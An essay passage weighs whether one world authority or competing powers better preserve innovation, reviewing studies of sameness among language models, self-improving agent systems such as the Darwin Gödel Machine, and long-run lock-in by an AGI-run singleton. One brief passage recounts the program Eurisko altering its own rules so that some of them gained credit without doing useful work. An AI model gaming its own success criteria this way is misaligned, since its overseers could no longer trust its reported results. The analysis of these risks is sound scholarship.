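A singleton whose regions governed themselves differently, as Bostrom suggests, could try to guarantee by rule that no region punishes anyone for work done elsewhere and that each accepts people and publications from the others. These rules would add free movement of ideas to the exit rights in Nozick's framework. Several research funds with separate budgets could give inventors the second chance that Columbus had.

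The singleton could also require every region to agree before a ban applied worldwide, which would create by law the protection that Europe got by accident when its censors disagreed. But the rule would block good bans as well as bad ones. Suppose ten regions decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of supporting a certain unwise ban. All ten would agree only about 11% of the time. If each instead had a 95% chance of supporting a ban on something very dangerous, all ten would agree only about 60% of the time. If eight regions were enough, the ban on the dangerous thing would almost always pass, but the unwise ban would also pass about two thirds of the time.

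A singleton that existed partly to control dangerous technology would therefore want an exception for emergencies, and it would have to decide what counted as an emergency. This exception would be the weakest point in the rules for exit, because an authority that feared an idea could call it dangerous.

European rulers gave up persecuting scholars largely because it didn't work. Mokyr writes that by the eighteenth century nearly all of them saw that they could not keep new ideas out. A singleton with effective control over its regions would not face this limit, so its tolerance would last only as long as it chose.

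A legal guarantee of tolerance can fail, as one did in France. In 1598 Henry IV gave French Protestants limited rights of worship in the Edict of Nantes and declared it perpetual and irrevocable. Louis XIV revoked it in 1685 and forbade ordinary Protestants to leave the country. Perhaps 200,000 left anyway. Within weeks of the revocation, the ruler of Brandenburg invited them to settle in his lands. Others went to England and the Dutch Republic, taking trades such as silk weaving with them.

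The military engineer Vauban urged Louis in 1689 to call the Protestants back, because France was losing money and skilled workers and its enemies were gaining soldiers. Louis refused, although he was at war with several of the countries that had taken them in. But he could not close the workshops of the silk weavers already working in London.

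## Can one AI system supply its own variety?

Louis XIV could not reach the weavers in London, and the people who judged their work there did not share his opinions. A singleton might be one AI system with nobody out of its reach, and its researchers might all be copies of one program. Even millions of copies may overlook the same possibilities if they all have the same training.

In the earlier example, ten funders with independent judgement approved 89 of the 100 good ideas between them, but ten copies that gave the same verdict on every idea would approve only the 20 that a single funder would.

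Copies of one AI system could share training data and methods, which could limit what they propose. They could also share standards for choosing among proposals, which could limit what they keep.

### The argument for many agents

Drawing on research on human groups, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep breakthroughs should come from diverse groups of AI agents, not from one superintelligent agent. Diverse groups search more widely and take longer to settle on an early favourite. For decades, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid while a few researchers kept working on the correct theory, that bacteria cause them. Some members of a group can also be cautious while others pursue long shots, which is hard for one researcher to do alone. Singer and Garzino Demo add that AI agents would avoid much of the friction that disagreement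 causes among people.

Part of their case rests on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. It concerns problem solvers who each improve a solution by their own method until that method finds nothing better. Under certain conditions, a group drawn at random from a large pool does better than a group of the pool's best individual performers.

Suppose five designs in a row have values 3, 1, 5, 8 and 2, and everyone starts at the first. Ann checks the next design along, sees that 1 is worse than 3, and stays put. Bob checks the design two places along, so he moves to 5, then finds that 2 is worse and stops. Ann can then continue from 5 to 8. Working alone, Bob does better than Ann, but ten copies of him would still stop at 5.

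The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem's assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, and that whenever one does, somebody in the pool can make progress. A large enough random group will include that person, while the best performers in a very large pool are all copies of the single best solver. This is an odd description of human experts, who differ from one another, but a fairly accurate description of one AI system running many copies.

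The size of the benefit also depends on the problem. In a 2019 study, Singer and other researchers varied how random the values of neighbouring solutions were and found that this affected the advantage of diverse groups. They advised against reading the result too broadly.

The theorem also doesn't show that the different methods have to belong to different agents. A solver that checked both the next design and the one after it would reach the 8 alone. The group needs a variety of methods, and one system might have that variety.

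Singer and Garzino Demo also draw on models of scientific communities. In Kevin Zollman's models, scientists choose between rival methods and see some of their colleagues' results. Groups that shared fewer results took longer to agree but more often settled on the better method. In 2017, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that this happens only in a narrow range of cases, where the better method is hard to identify. In Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's model, scientists who avoided approaches others had already tried discovered more than those who followed others. In 2015, Jason McKenzie Alexander and colleagues traced that result partly to errors in the model.

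Even if these results hold, a single owner could use them by limiting what its copies tell one another, as the experimenters in Montpellier did with their students. The harder problem is making the copies different to begin with. Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways:

- Add randomness, so that copies of one model choose less likely words and explore options they would otherwise miss.
- Give copies different roles, such as an economist and a political theorist analysing the same crisis.
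- Use models with different training data or different designs, whose mistakes are least likely to coincide.

Some think that asking one model to criticize its own work doesn't supply enough variety. If its training data left out a particular chemical interaction, the model would generally have the same gap as a critic that it had as an author.

Their paper opposes relying on a single model, which is different from opposing a single authority. They imagine an ecosystem of AI research groups with artificial granting agencies, because a cautious manager in charge of everything might suppress a wild idea before it could develop. One owner could set this up if it left the groups alone.

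### How alike are language models?

If models from different companies gave very different answers, an owner could get variety by using several of them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 25 language models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real users' questions. They compared the answers using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Two matching lists have a similarity score of 1, while unrelated texts score near 0.

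In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these scores lacked a proper comparison. The original study compared them with the scores of pairs of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to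 three times as often, so some sameness remained, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

Models may also have inherited the river metaphor from people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity. To learn whether models' answers vary less than people's, researchers need people's answers to the same questions. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different makers, asking them to list unusual uses for objects such as a fork.

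The models' individual lists were about as original as people's, but they were more alike. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average difference between two models' lists was 0.459, compared with 0.738 for two people's lists. Some of the gap came from how the models phrased their answers. When the researchers counted only one-word answers, it narrowed to 0.708 for models against 0.850 for people. Telling the models to be as bold and original as possible raised their original figure to 0.576, still well below the human level. These were 2024 models taking short tests, so the results are only a rough guide to how newer systems would do research.

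Wenger and Kenett also compared five Meta models with models from different companies. The average differences were almost equal, at 0.441 and 0.445. With so few models, the test could easily have missed a real difference. But if rival companies train their models on much the same text, a singleton that used one family of models might lose little variety compared with today's market.

Mistakes are easier to compare than ideas, because researchers know the right answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

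On the larger leaderboard, sharing both a maker and an underlying design added about 14 percentage points to a pair's agreement. On the smaller one, sharing a maker added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The study's estimates for the smaller leaderboard imply that two models one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Better models may therefore be more alike in their remaining mistakes, even when rival firms build them.

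*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which would affect the figures.

### Do AI researchers propose the same things?

Research ideas are closer to open-ended innovation than metaphors or quiz answers are. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) classified ideas by the kinds of opportunity they pursued and method they used. The models' ideas clustered around connecting existing lines of work and combining known methods, while published human papers spread more widely. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) gave agents a shared set of starting papers in each field. The agents produced many coherent ideas,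 but these did not appear to expand the frontier of exploration much.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) measured how closely populations of agents matched what human researchers cited and proposed. On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level for citations and 18% for ideas, and no population reached half on either. Because the test measures resemblance, a good idea that no human had yet published would count as a miss. When the researchers changed what they told the agents, the variety of papers they cited differed about threefold between methods, but the agents' closeness to human research hardly changed.

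Rewording requests has a similarly limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for startling or unusual metaphors made the texts more varied and cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise found that prompts could make individual ideas rarer, but the models as a group still favoured digital and technological solutions.

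### Competition under one owner

These studies mostly asked models for ideas and counted the responses. Several systems from 2025 instead let a model's proposals compete over many rounds. In each system, one laboratory owns all the competing proposals.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve prompts its language models with some of the programs it has already stored, and the models generate changes. As in MAP-Elites, a program can be kept without being the best overall.

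The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to AI agents that write code. Each agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools, but the underlying language model stays the same. The program chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents, lets it modify itself, and tests the result on programming tasks. Agents that still work join the archive, even if they score worse than their parents.

Google's AI co-scientist proposes scientific hypotheses for a goal that a researcher sets. Several agents, all running on Google's Gemini models, write, criticize and combine hypotheses. A ranking agent then holds a tournament, comparing pairs of hypotheses through simulated debates. Winners gain points under the Elo rating system used in chess.

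| System | What varies | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | An automatic test that people supply |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' own code | Programming tasks with known tests |
| AI co-scientist | Hypotheses and research plans | A language model, then human scientists and laboratory experiments |

Researchers can test what variety contributes by removing it. When DeepMind made AlphaEvolve start from the same initial program every time, instead of building on earlier ones, it did markedly worse on the mathematical problems tested. It also did worse with only a small language model, so the evolving population did not make up for a weaker source of ideas.

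The Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of earlier agents to build on, raised its score on a set of real software problems from 20% to 50%. A version without the archive, which always modified the latest agent, improved much less. Some ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them. This is good evidence that one owner can preserve stepping stones, at least when it has a fixed test and a program that cannot discard the archive.

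The evidence for the co-scientist's tournament is less direct. Its higher-rated answers to difficult science questions were more often correct, and ratings rose with computing time. This suggests the judge can recognize good answers to questions that experts have settled. These results don't show how much the tournament adds or whether it discards unusual hypotheses.

In 2026, researchers began to vary the evaluators as well. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves AI agents together with the evaluators that grade them. One evaluator stays fixed for a period and grades every agent, while challengers compete to replace it by scoring well on examples with known correct answers. In a test on writing papers, a panel of reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers, up from 21.8%.

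The method also trained a reviewer on AI-generated papers that an earlier reviewer had wrongly accepted, and the new reviewer was equally strict about human and machine writing. A system can therefore correct some of its own judges' weaknesses. But the correction depended on answers from outside the contest, and a paper that pleases reviewers may not contain anything new.

### What one model can do when something else checks it

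In 2024 Google DeepMind tested its AlphaProof system on that year's six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After people translated the problems into Lean by hand, AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved.

Attempts with a shared origin can still include a proof that nearly all the contestants missed, although the people who set the problems already knew how to solve them. A checker like Lean makes this possible because its check doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so the model can try thousands of approaches even if it would have misjudged most of them. But Lean can confirm only that a proof is correct. Mathematicians still have to decide whether a theorem is interesting and whether it leads to further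 work.

AI agents have done less well at research without a checker. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that reviewed the literature impressively and ran real experiments on two research questions. They produced minor findings that interested the researchers who wrote the original papers, but did not substantively answer the questions. The agents committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. To prevent this, the organizers had required 48 hours of exploration before writing, unless another agent judged that less was enough.

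### Solving problems and opening new ones

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, distinguish solving a problem within a given frame from changing the frame. A frame includes the concepts available, the kinds of answer allowed and the test of success. Finding a faster sorting program doesn't change the frame, but inventing negative numbers or the concept of entropy made new questions possible. The ability to change frames matters more for open-ended innovation.

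They identify two obstacles for current AI systems. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new concepts and keeping them for reuse. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a new concept whose value will appear only later.

They call a new concept useful if it meets two conditions. Adding it must shorten the total description of the solutions to a family of problems, including the description of the concept itself. It must also let the system solve some problems that it could not solve before with the same amount of searching.

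Suppose that describing a new concept takes 20 symbols and that the concept shortens each solution from 15 symbols to 8. Using the concept raises the total from 15 symbols to 28 for one problem, but lowers it from 150 to 100 for ten. A judge who had seen only one or two of the problems would reject the concept, and the others might be problems that nobody can state until the concept exists.

Cao and Yang rank AI systems on four levels by how much of the frame each can change. AlphaEvolve is on the second level because it improves programs in a loop while people supply the language and the test. The AI co-scientist is on the third because it can explore different hypotheses and research plans, but people still choose the domain and the standards. Cao and Yang think the Red Queen system partly addresses the verifier gap. They put no current system on the top level, where a system would invent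 lasting concepts and revise its own standards.

The ladder is a conceptual scheme, and Cao and Yang have not tested whether an AI could reach the top rung. Their examples also set a very high standard, since few human researchers invent a concept like entropy. Humanity meets that standard partly because many people pursue ideas that look useless to everyone else, and Cao and Yang suggest that AI may need similar populations of explorers.

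Letting a system revise its own standards is also risky. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, could change the rules it used to decide what was worth exploring, and some of its rules ended up getting credit without doing anything useful. A singleton that judged its own inventions could record many false successes in the same way.

### Shared origin or shared judgement?

Shared judgement seems to limit copies of one AI system more than the similarity of their proposals does. An owner can widen the range of proposals by varying the copies' training, giving them different roles or archiving unusual proposals, without knowing which are good. Finding a better judge is harder, because a judge with the same training may have the same blind spot.

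Kim and colleagues found that when one model marked another's answers, it gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. It gave stronger models too little credit because it could not recognize correct answers to questions that it got wrong. Such a judge would tend to reject ideas beyond its own understanding. Jiang and colleagues found that AI judges matched human ratings less well where people disagreed with one another, as they often do about new kinds of things.

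Shared origin also matters, because the agents that narrowed scientific exploration did so when proposing ideas, before any judge had chosen among them. No study described here varied the proposers and the judges separately to see which change produced more lasting variety. A useful experiment would compare sending one model's ideas to several dissimilar judges with sending several dissimilar models' ideas to one judge.

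An owner can also look outside its system for ways to judge ideas. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that when differently built models disagree, the system should find out why and choose an experiment that can settle the matter, instead of averaging their answers. An experiment can show which of two theories is wrong, but not which questions are worth testing. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) reports mathematician Terence Tao's warning that delegating questions to AI weakens people's sense of which ones are difficult, making the few far-reaching ones harder to spot.

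People could supply much of the missing judgement. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the researchers behind 121,640 recent preprints to assess AI ideas derived from their own papers, and found that simple automated judges were a poor substitute. A machine singleton could consult people in this way, or let them choose for themselves, as Picbreeder's users did. But this would help only if their opinions did not come from the same system. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small set of human answers to compare with the models' answers, but abandoned the effort because they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human ones.

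## Which arrangement stays open over the very long run?

Over thousands of years, any arrangement might lose its sources of new things without anyone intending it, much as survey answers become more alike when people let a language model write them. Competition could use up the spare resources that experiments need, or end when one side wins. A singleton could become so secure that nothing forces it to change. We can't tell from history which danger is greater, because no singleton has existed and no human rivalry has lasted long enough, so the arguments depend on models and their assumptions.

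### Burning the cosmic commons

Robin Hanson worries that a world government would rot, but he also wrote a warning about a future with nobody in charge. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled settlers spreading between stars. Each settlement grows for a while and then launches ships towards other stars. Nobody enforces property rights in empty stars, so whoever lands first keeps them. The number of new settlements that one settlement founds is

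G = R(s) / (C × A),

where R(s) is what it can spend on ships after growing for s years, C is the cost of a ship, and A is the number of ships it must launch for one to arrive.

Suppose a settlement has the resources to build 1,000 slow ships and one in 100 arrives, so it founds 10 new settlements (G = 10). Some settlers could instead build faster ships that each take ten times the resources. They would found only one new settlement, but it would be ahead of everyone else's. As long as settlements at the front have resources to spare, some settlers can use them to build faster ships and pull ahead. The front stops accelerating only when nothing is left over. Each settlement there then founds one successor on average and loses nearly all its ships on the way.

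A settlement at the front that spent a tenth of its resources on music or pure mathematics would found only 0.9 successors on average. After fifty generations, 1,000 such settlements would have about five descendants left, even if nobody disliked these pursuits. The settlements could survive by travelling more slowly, but they would fall behind and find fewer empty stars.

However, the model assumes that technology no longer changes, which Hanson thinks plausible once people know the laws of physics and have explored most designs. It therefore describes competition after invention has largely stopped, and can't show that competition would cause it to stop. If better ships were still possible, selection would favour settlers who looked for them, though it might not favour much other research.

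The model also allows for variety behind the front. Hanson compares the first settlers to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the trunks. They are in a hurry, so they pass over resources that take a long time to exploit, and slower settlers with different preferences could use these later. Hanson thinks his neglect of these slower waves is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

Hanson's result also needs many generations of settlers, and there might be very few. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, contrasts Hanson's short hops with a plan in which a civilization sends self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy, where they then spread to the stars. After two generations, 1,000 music-loving settlements would still have 810 successors. The strength of selection would therefore depend partly on how far a probe can travel.

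### When only growth pays

Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on space travel. Its main examples are uploads, minds copied from brains into computers. Uploads could reproduce as fast as they could buy hardware, so evolution could act on them far more quickly than on people.

In one scenario, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized programs because this is more efficient, until no conscious minds remain. In another, they stay conscious but stop playing, joking and making art, because those who only work multiply faster.

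Small differences in spending are enough for one group to far outgrow another. Suppose one group invests everything it can and grows by 5% a year, while another that starts at the same size spends some of its income on art and grows by 4.5%. After a thousand years the first group is nearly 120 times as large as the second.

Bostrom's objection is about value, since he allows that such evolution might go on producing complex and intelligent forms of organization. A world without conscious minds could still be open-ended in the sense used by researchers in artificial life. The danger for novelty is that groups under this much pressure could pursue only research that soon helps them grow. The early steps towards ambitious inventions rarely look useful, as Lehman and Stanley argue, so a perfectly efficient contest might discard many of them. A less efficient one would leave people the time and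 money to pursue them.

Bostrom's remedy is a singleton that changes what selection favours. In the example, it could tax the faster-growing group until both groups grew by 4.5%. The tax would have to reach everyone, because an independent group growing at 5% would eventually outgrow all the others. The singleton would also have to stop any group inside it from becoming strong enough to overturn the arrangement. It could also use these powers to tax experiments so heavily that nobody tried them.

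### Assadi's three ways out

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks fast technological change currently protects people from this, because each technology gives way to the next before competition has eliminated every practice that doesn't suit it. If invention slowed down, competition would have time to eliminate those practices, so on this view innovation helps preserve the variety it depends on.

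Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future.

**A world government** could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. In its favour, Assadi notes that the largest political units have tended to grow, from bands of hunter-gatherers to modern superpowers. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and a world government might not last. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth will remain habitable.

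**Strong coordination between independent powers** could do the same without a common ruler. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, and moved one spot along each day. They enforced the rules themselves. States have made similar agreements to limit ozone-damaging gases. Future states might make more ambitious treaties credible by depositing large sums they would lose by cheating, or by jointly building robots to enforce the terms.

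Technology could also make cheating easier. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but secretly cheated. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling a weapon it had kept.

If defence had a strong advantage over attack, societies could ignore their competitors. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, the hunter-gatherers there could keep their way of life while farmers took over most of the fertile land elsewhere. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach, but nobody knows whether advanced weapons will favour attack or defence before then. People might also have to consume less now to claim territory that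 only their distant descendants would enjoy.

Assadi argues that it is hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these conditions. Anyone who accepts this can estimate a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

With chances of 50%, 70% and 70%, the minimum is about 25%. Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, but he argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident about at least one of the three.

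An evolutionary future could still produce novelty. Nobody chose the spread of farming, yet writing, cities and metalworking followed. Conversely, a society that avoids an evolutionary future might choose to stop inventing. Of the three conditions, strong defence seems to favour variety most, because a stagnant society could not stop the others from experimenting. But if societies were too far apart to exchange ideas, each would have to make every discovery itself.

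### How rivalry can end without a plan

A competitive world might become a singleton before anyone decided that it should. Assadi estimates that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. He suggests that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% today to, say, 95%, which might let it conquer everyone else.

Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same gain would take a country from 15% of world output to about 75%, which is less dramatic than "17-fold" sounds. A weaker country might still be able to defend itself. North Korea, for example, has far more influence than its small economy would suggest, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul.

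A country or company that was briefly ahead might outgrow its rivals for good without fighting them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that the solar system contains vast resources that nobody owns, which the leader could claim. The essay gives the example of a billionfold increase in energy compared with the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Sandberg's analysis suggests that a lead would be just as decisive further out. If two groups race to settle the universe and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send a probe to every target its rival chooses and use the extra resources to make its probes faster. The weaker group's best chance is to launch early and in secret. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably take a settled region by force, because the settlers could destroy its resources first. If so, a modest early lead could permanently decide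 who owns distant galaxies.

A singleton could also form without conquest if rivals came to share the same values. Assadi already sees signs of convergence between countries, such as similar rules on human cloning. He also lists reasons why values might converge further, for example because better evidence resolves disagreements that are really about facts. Convergence would make treaties easier to reach, but it could also remove the differences in judgement that once let a rejected inventor try elsewhere.

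If a competitive world has a 2% chance per century of becoming a permanent singleton, the chance that it is still competitive after ten thousand years is about 13%. Preserving rivals for that long would probably take deliberate effort, such as alliances against whichever power was ahead.

### Lock-in

In existing states, disruptions such as conquest often bring changes that the rulers would not have chosen, and even a ruler's death can be enough. Mao Zedong had opposed household farming, but two years after he died, the villagers of Xiaogang divided their land among households. A secure singleton might prevent such disruptions, and the result could be lock-in.

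Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people, could help a set of laws last. Assadi points out that an AGI enforcing the laws would not age or die, and could keep exact copies of its goals. If its goals drifted, operators might reset it to an earlier version. Medicine could have a similar effect by keeping the same human leaders alive indefinitely.

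*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that events this century could have effects about as lasting as those of extinction. Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists possible causes, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space. MacAskill isn't confident that any of them will occur. He expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control.

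MacAskill's estimate is a personal judgement about the future's value, not its inventiveness. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical response, finds his case for lasting effects surprisingly strong but sees no evidence that those effects would predictably change the future's expected value. That objection matters less here, because a permanent ban on experiments would reduce novelty whether it made the world better or worse.

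Lock-in can happen in stages. An authority that could secure itself for only fifty years might use that time to develop technology that secured it for another five hundred. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the hope that medicine might extend people's lives faster than they age.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in a passage of *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that Assadi quotes, gives one reason a secure authority would stop innovating. He argues that a global totalitarian state would have no outside world to show its rulers that a better way of life was possible. It could no longer borrow ideas from freer societies, but it would not need to, because it could stagnate without falling behind.

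Caplan adds that stagnation could make the regime more stable. Its officials could follow the rule "Avoid all change", which is easier to apply than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. For example, officials who refused all new devices would not have to predict how people might use a new kind of radio.

Caplan was describing a totalitarian regime, and his argument applies less directly to a democratic singleton. Its citizens might want new medicines and entertainments, and might vote out a government that banned them. But they would still have no outside society to compare their own with.

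One part of a system can also stay fixed while the rest keeps producing novelty. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, the rules by which cells translate genes into proteins, and it has barely changed in billions of years. Organisms kept diversifying because the code places very few limits on what they can become. A singleton might similarly fix a few rules, such as a right to experiment and a ban on the most destructive weapons, and leave everything else open. If nobody could change those rules, inventors could rely on them, but any mistakes in them would be permanent.

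### Which mistakes can people undo?

A competitive world can later become a singleton, by agreement or conquest, but a secure singleton may be unable to become competitive again. This is a reason to wait, because people who stay independent for another thousand years can still form a singleton afterwards, when they know more about what a good one would look like.

If AI systems make most of the important decisions, the number of systems matters too. A single dominant system would have to be right the first time. With a very large population of systems, builders could learn from a badly designed one and improve the next, and no single failure would decide everything. A world with only a few powerful systems would allow fewer corrections, and a merger or victory could quickly reduce the few to one. But Bostrom's scenarios also involve a huge population of systems that copy themselves, and the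 conditions that allow more corrections also give selection more chances to change the systems' goals.

The case for waiting is weaker if the competitive world might destroy itself first. Suppose that a singleton founded today has a 50% chance of locking in stagnation, and that two thousand years of further thought would cut this to 30%. If the competitive world has a 0.5% chance per century of ending in an unrecoverable war, it survives the wait about 90% of the time, and waiting raises the chance of an inventive future from 50% to about 63%. If the risk is 2% per century, it survives only 67% of the time, and waiting lowers the chance to about 47%. Waiting and founding the singleton today are equally good at a risk of about 1.7% per century.

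Competition can also close off options without a war. Assadi points out that competition may already have changed what people value by the time they decide to stop it. The descendants of uploads who had stopped making art might see no reason to start making art again.

Space settlement could make competition itself irreversible. An authority on Earth can't quickly stop ships already travelling close to the speed of light, and Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, doubts that anyone could enforce property rights so far from home. Once independent settlers had spread far enough, nobody could unite them. Hanson writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". On that view, a competitive world can't leave the choice open indefinitely. The case for waiting is strongest while people all live within reach of one another.

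Dispersal might nonetheless be good for novelty. Bostrom's definition allows many singletons if they are too far apart to affect one another, and each might stagnate or flourish separately. How much they differed would depend on who founded them. If one group reached the distant galaxies before all its rivals, as in Sandberg's race, every settlement might begin with the same values and institutions.

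A singleton might also be less permanent than its founders expected. If Hanson is right that large governments rot, the decay could eventually break it up and let rivals re-emerge. But if the collapse also destroyed much of the world's knowledge, it would set innovation back.

The founders of a world authority could instead make it temporary. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, suggests explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. The authority's charter could, for example, expire after a hundred years unless every region voted to renew it. But if the authority did not want to give up power, it could ignore the charter as easily as it could ignore a court's judgment.
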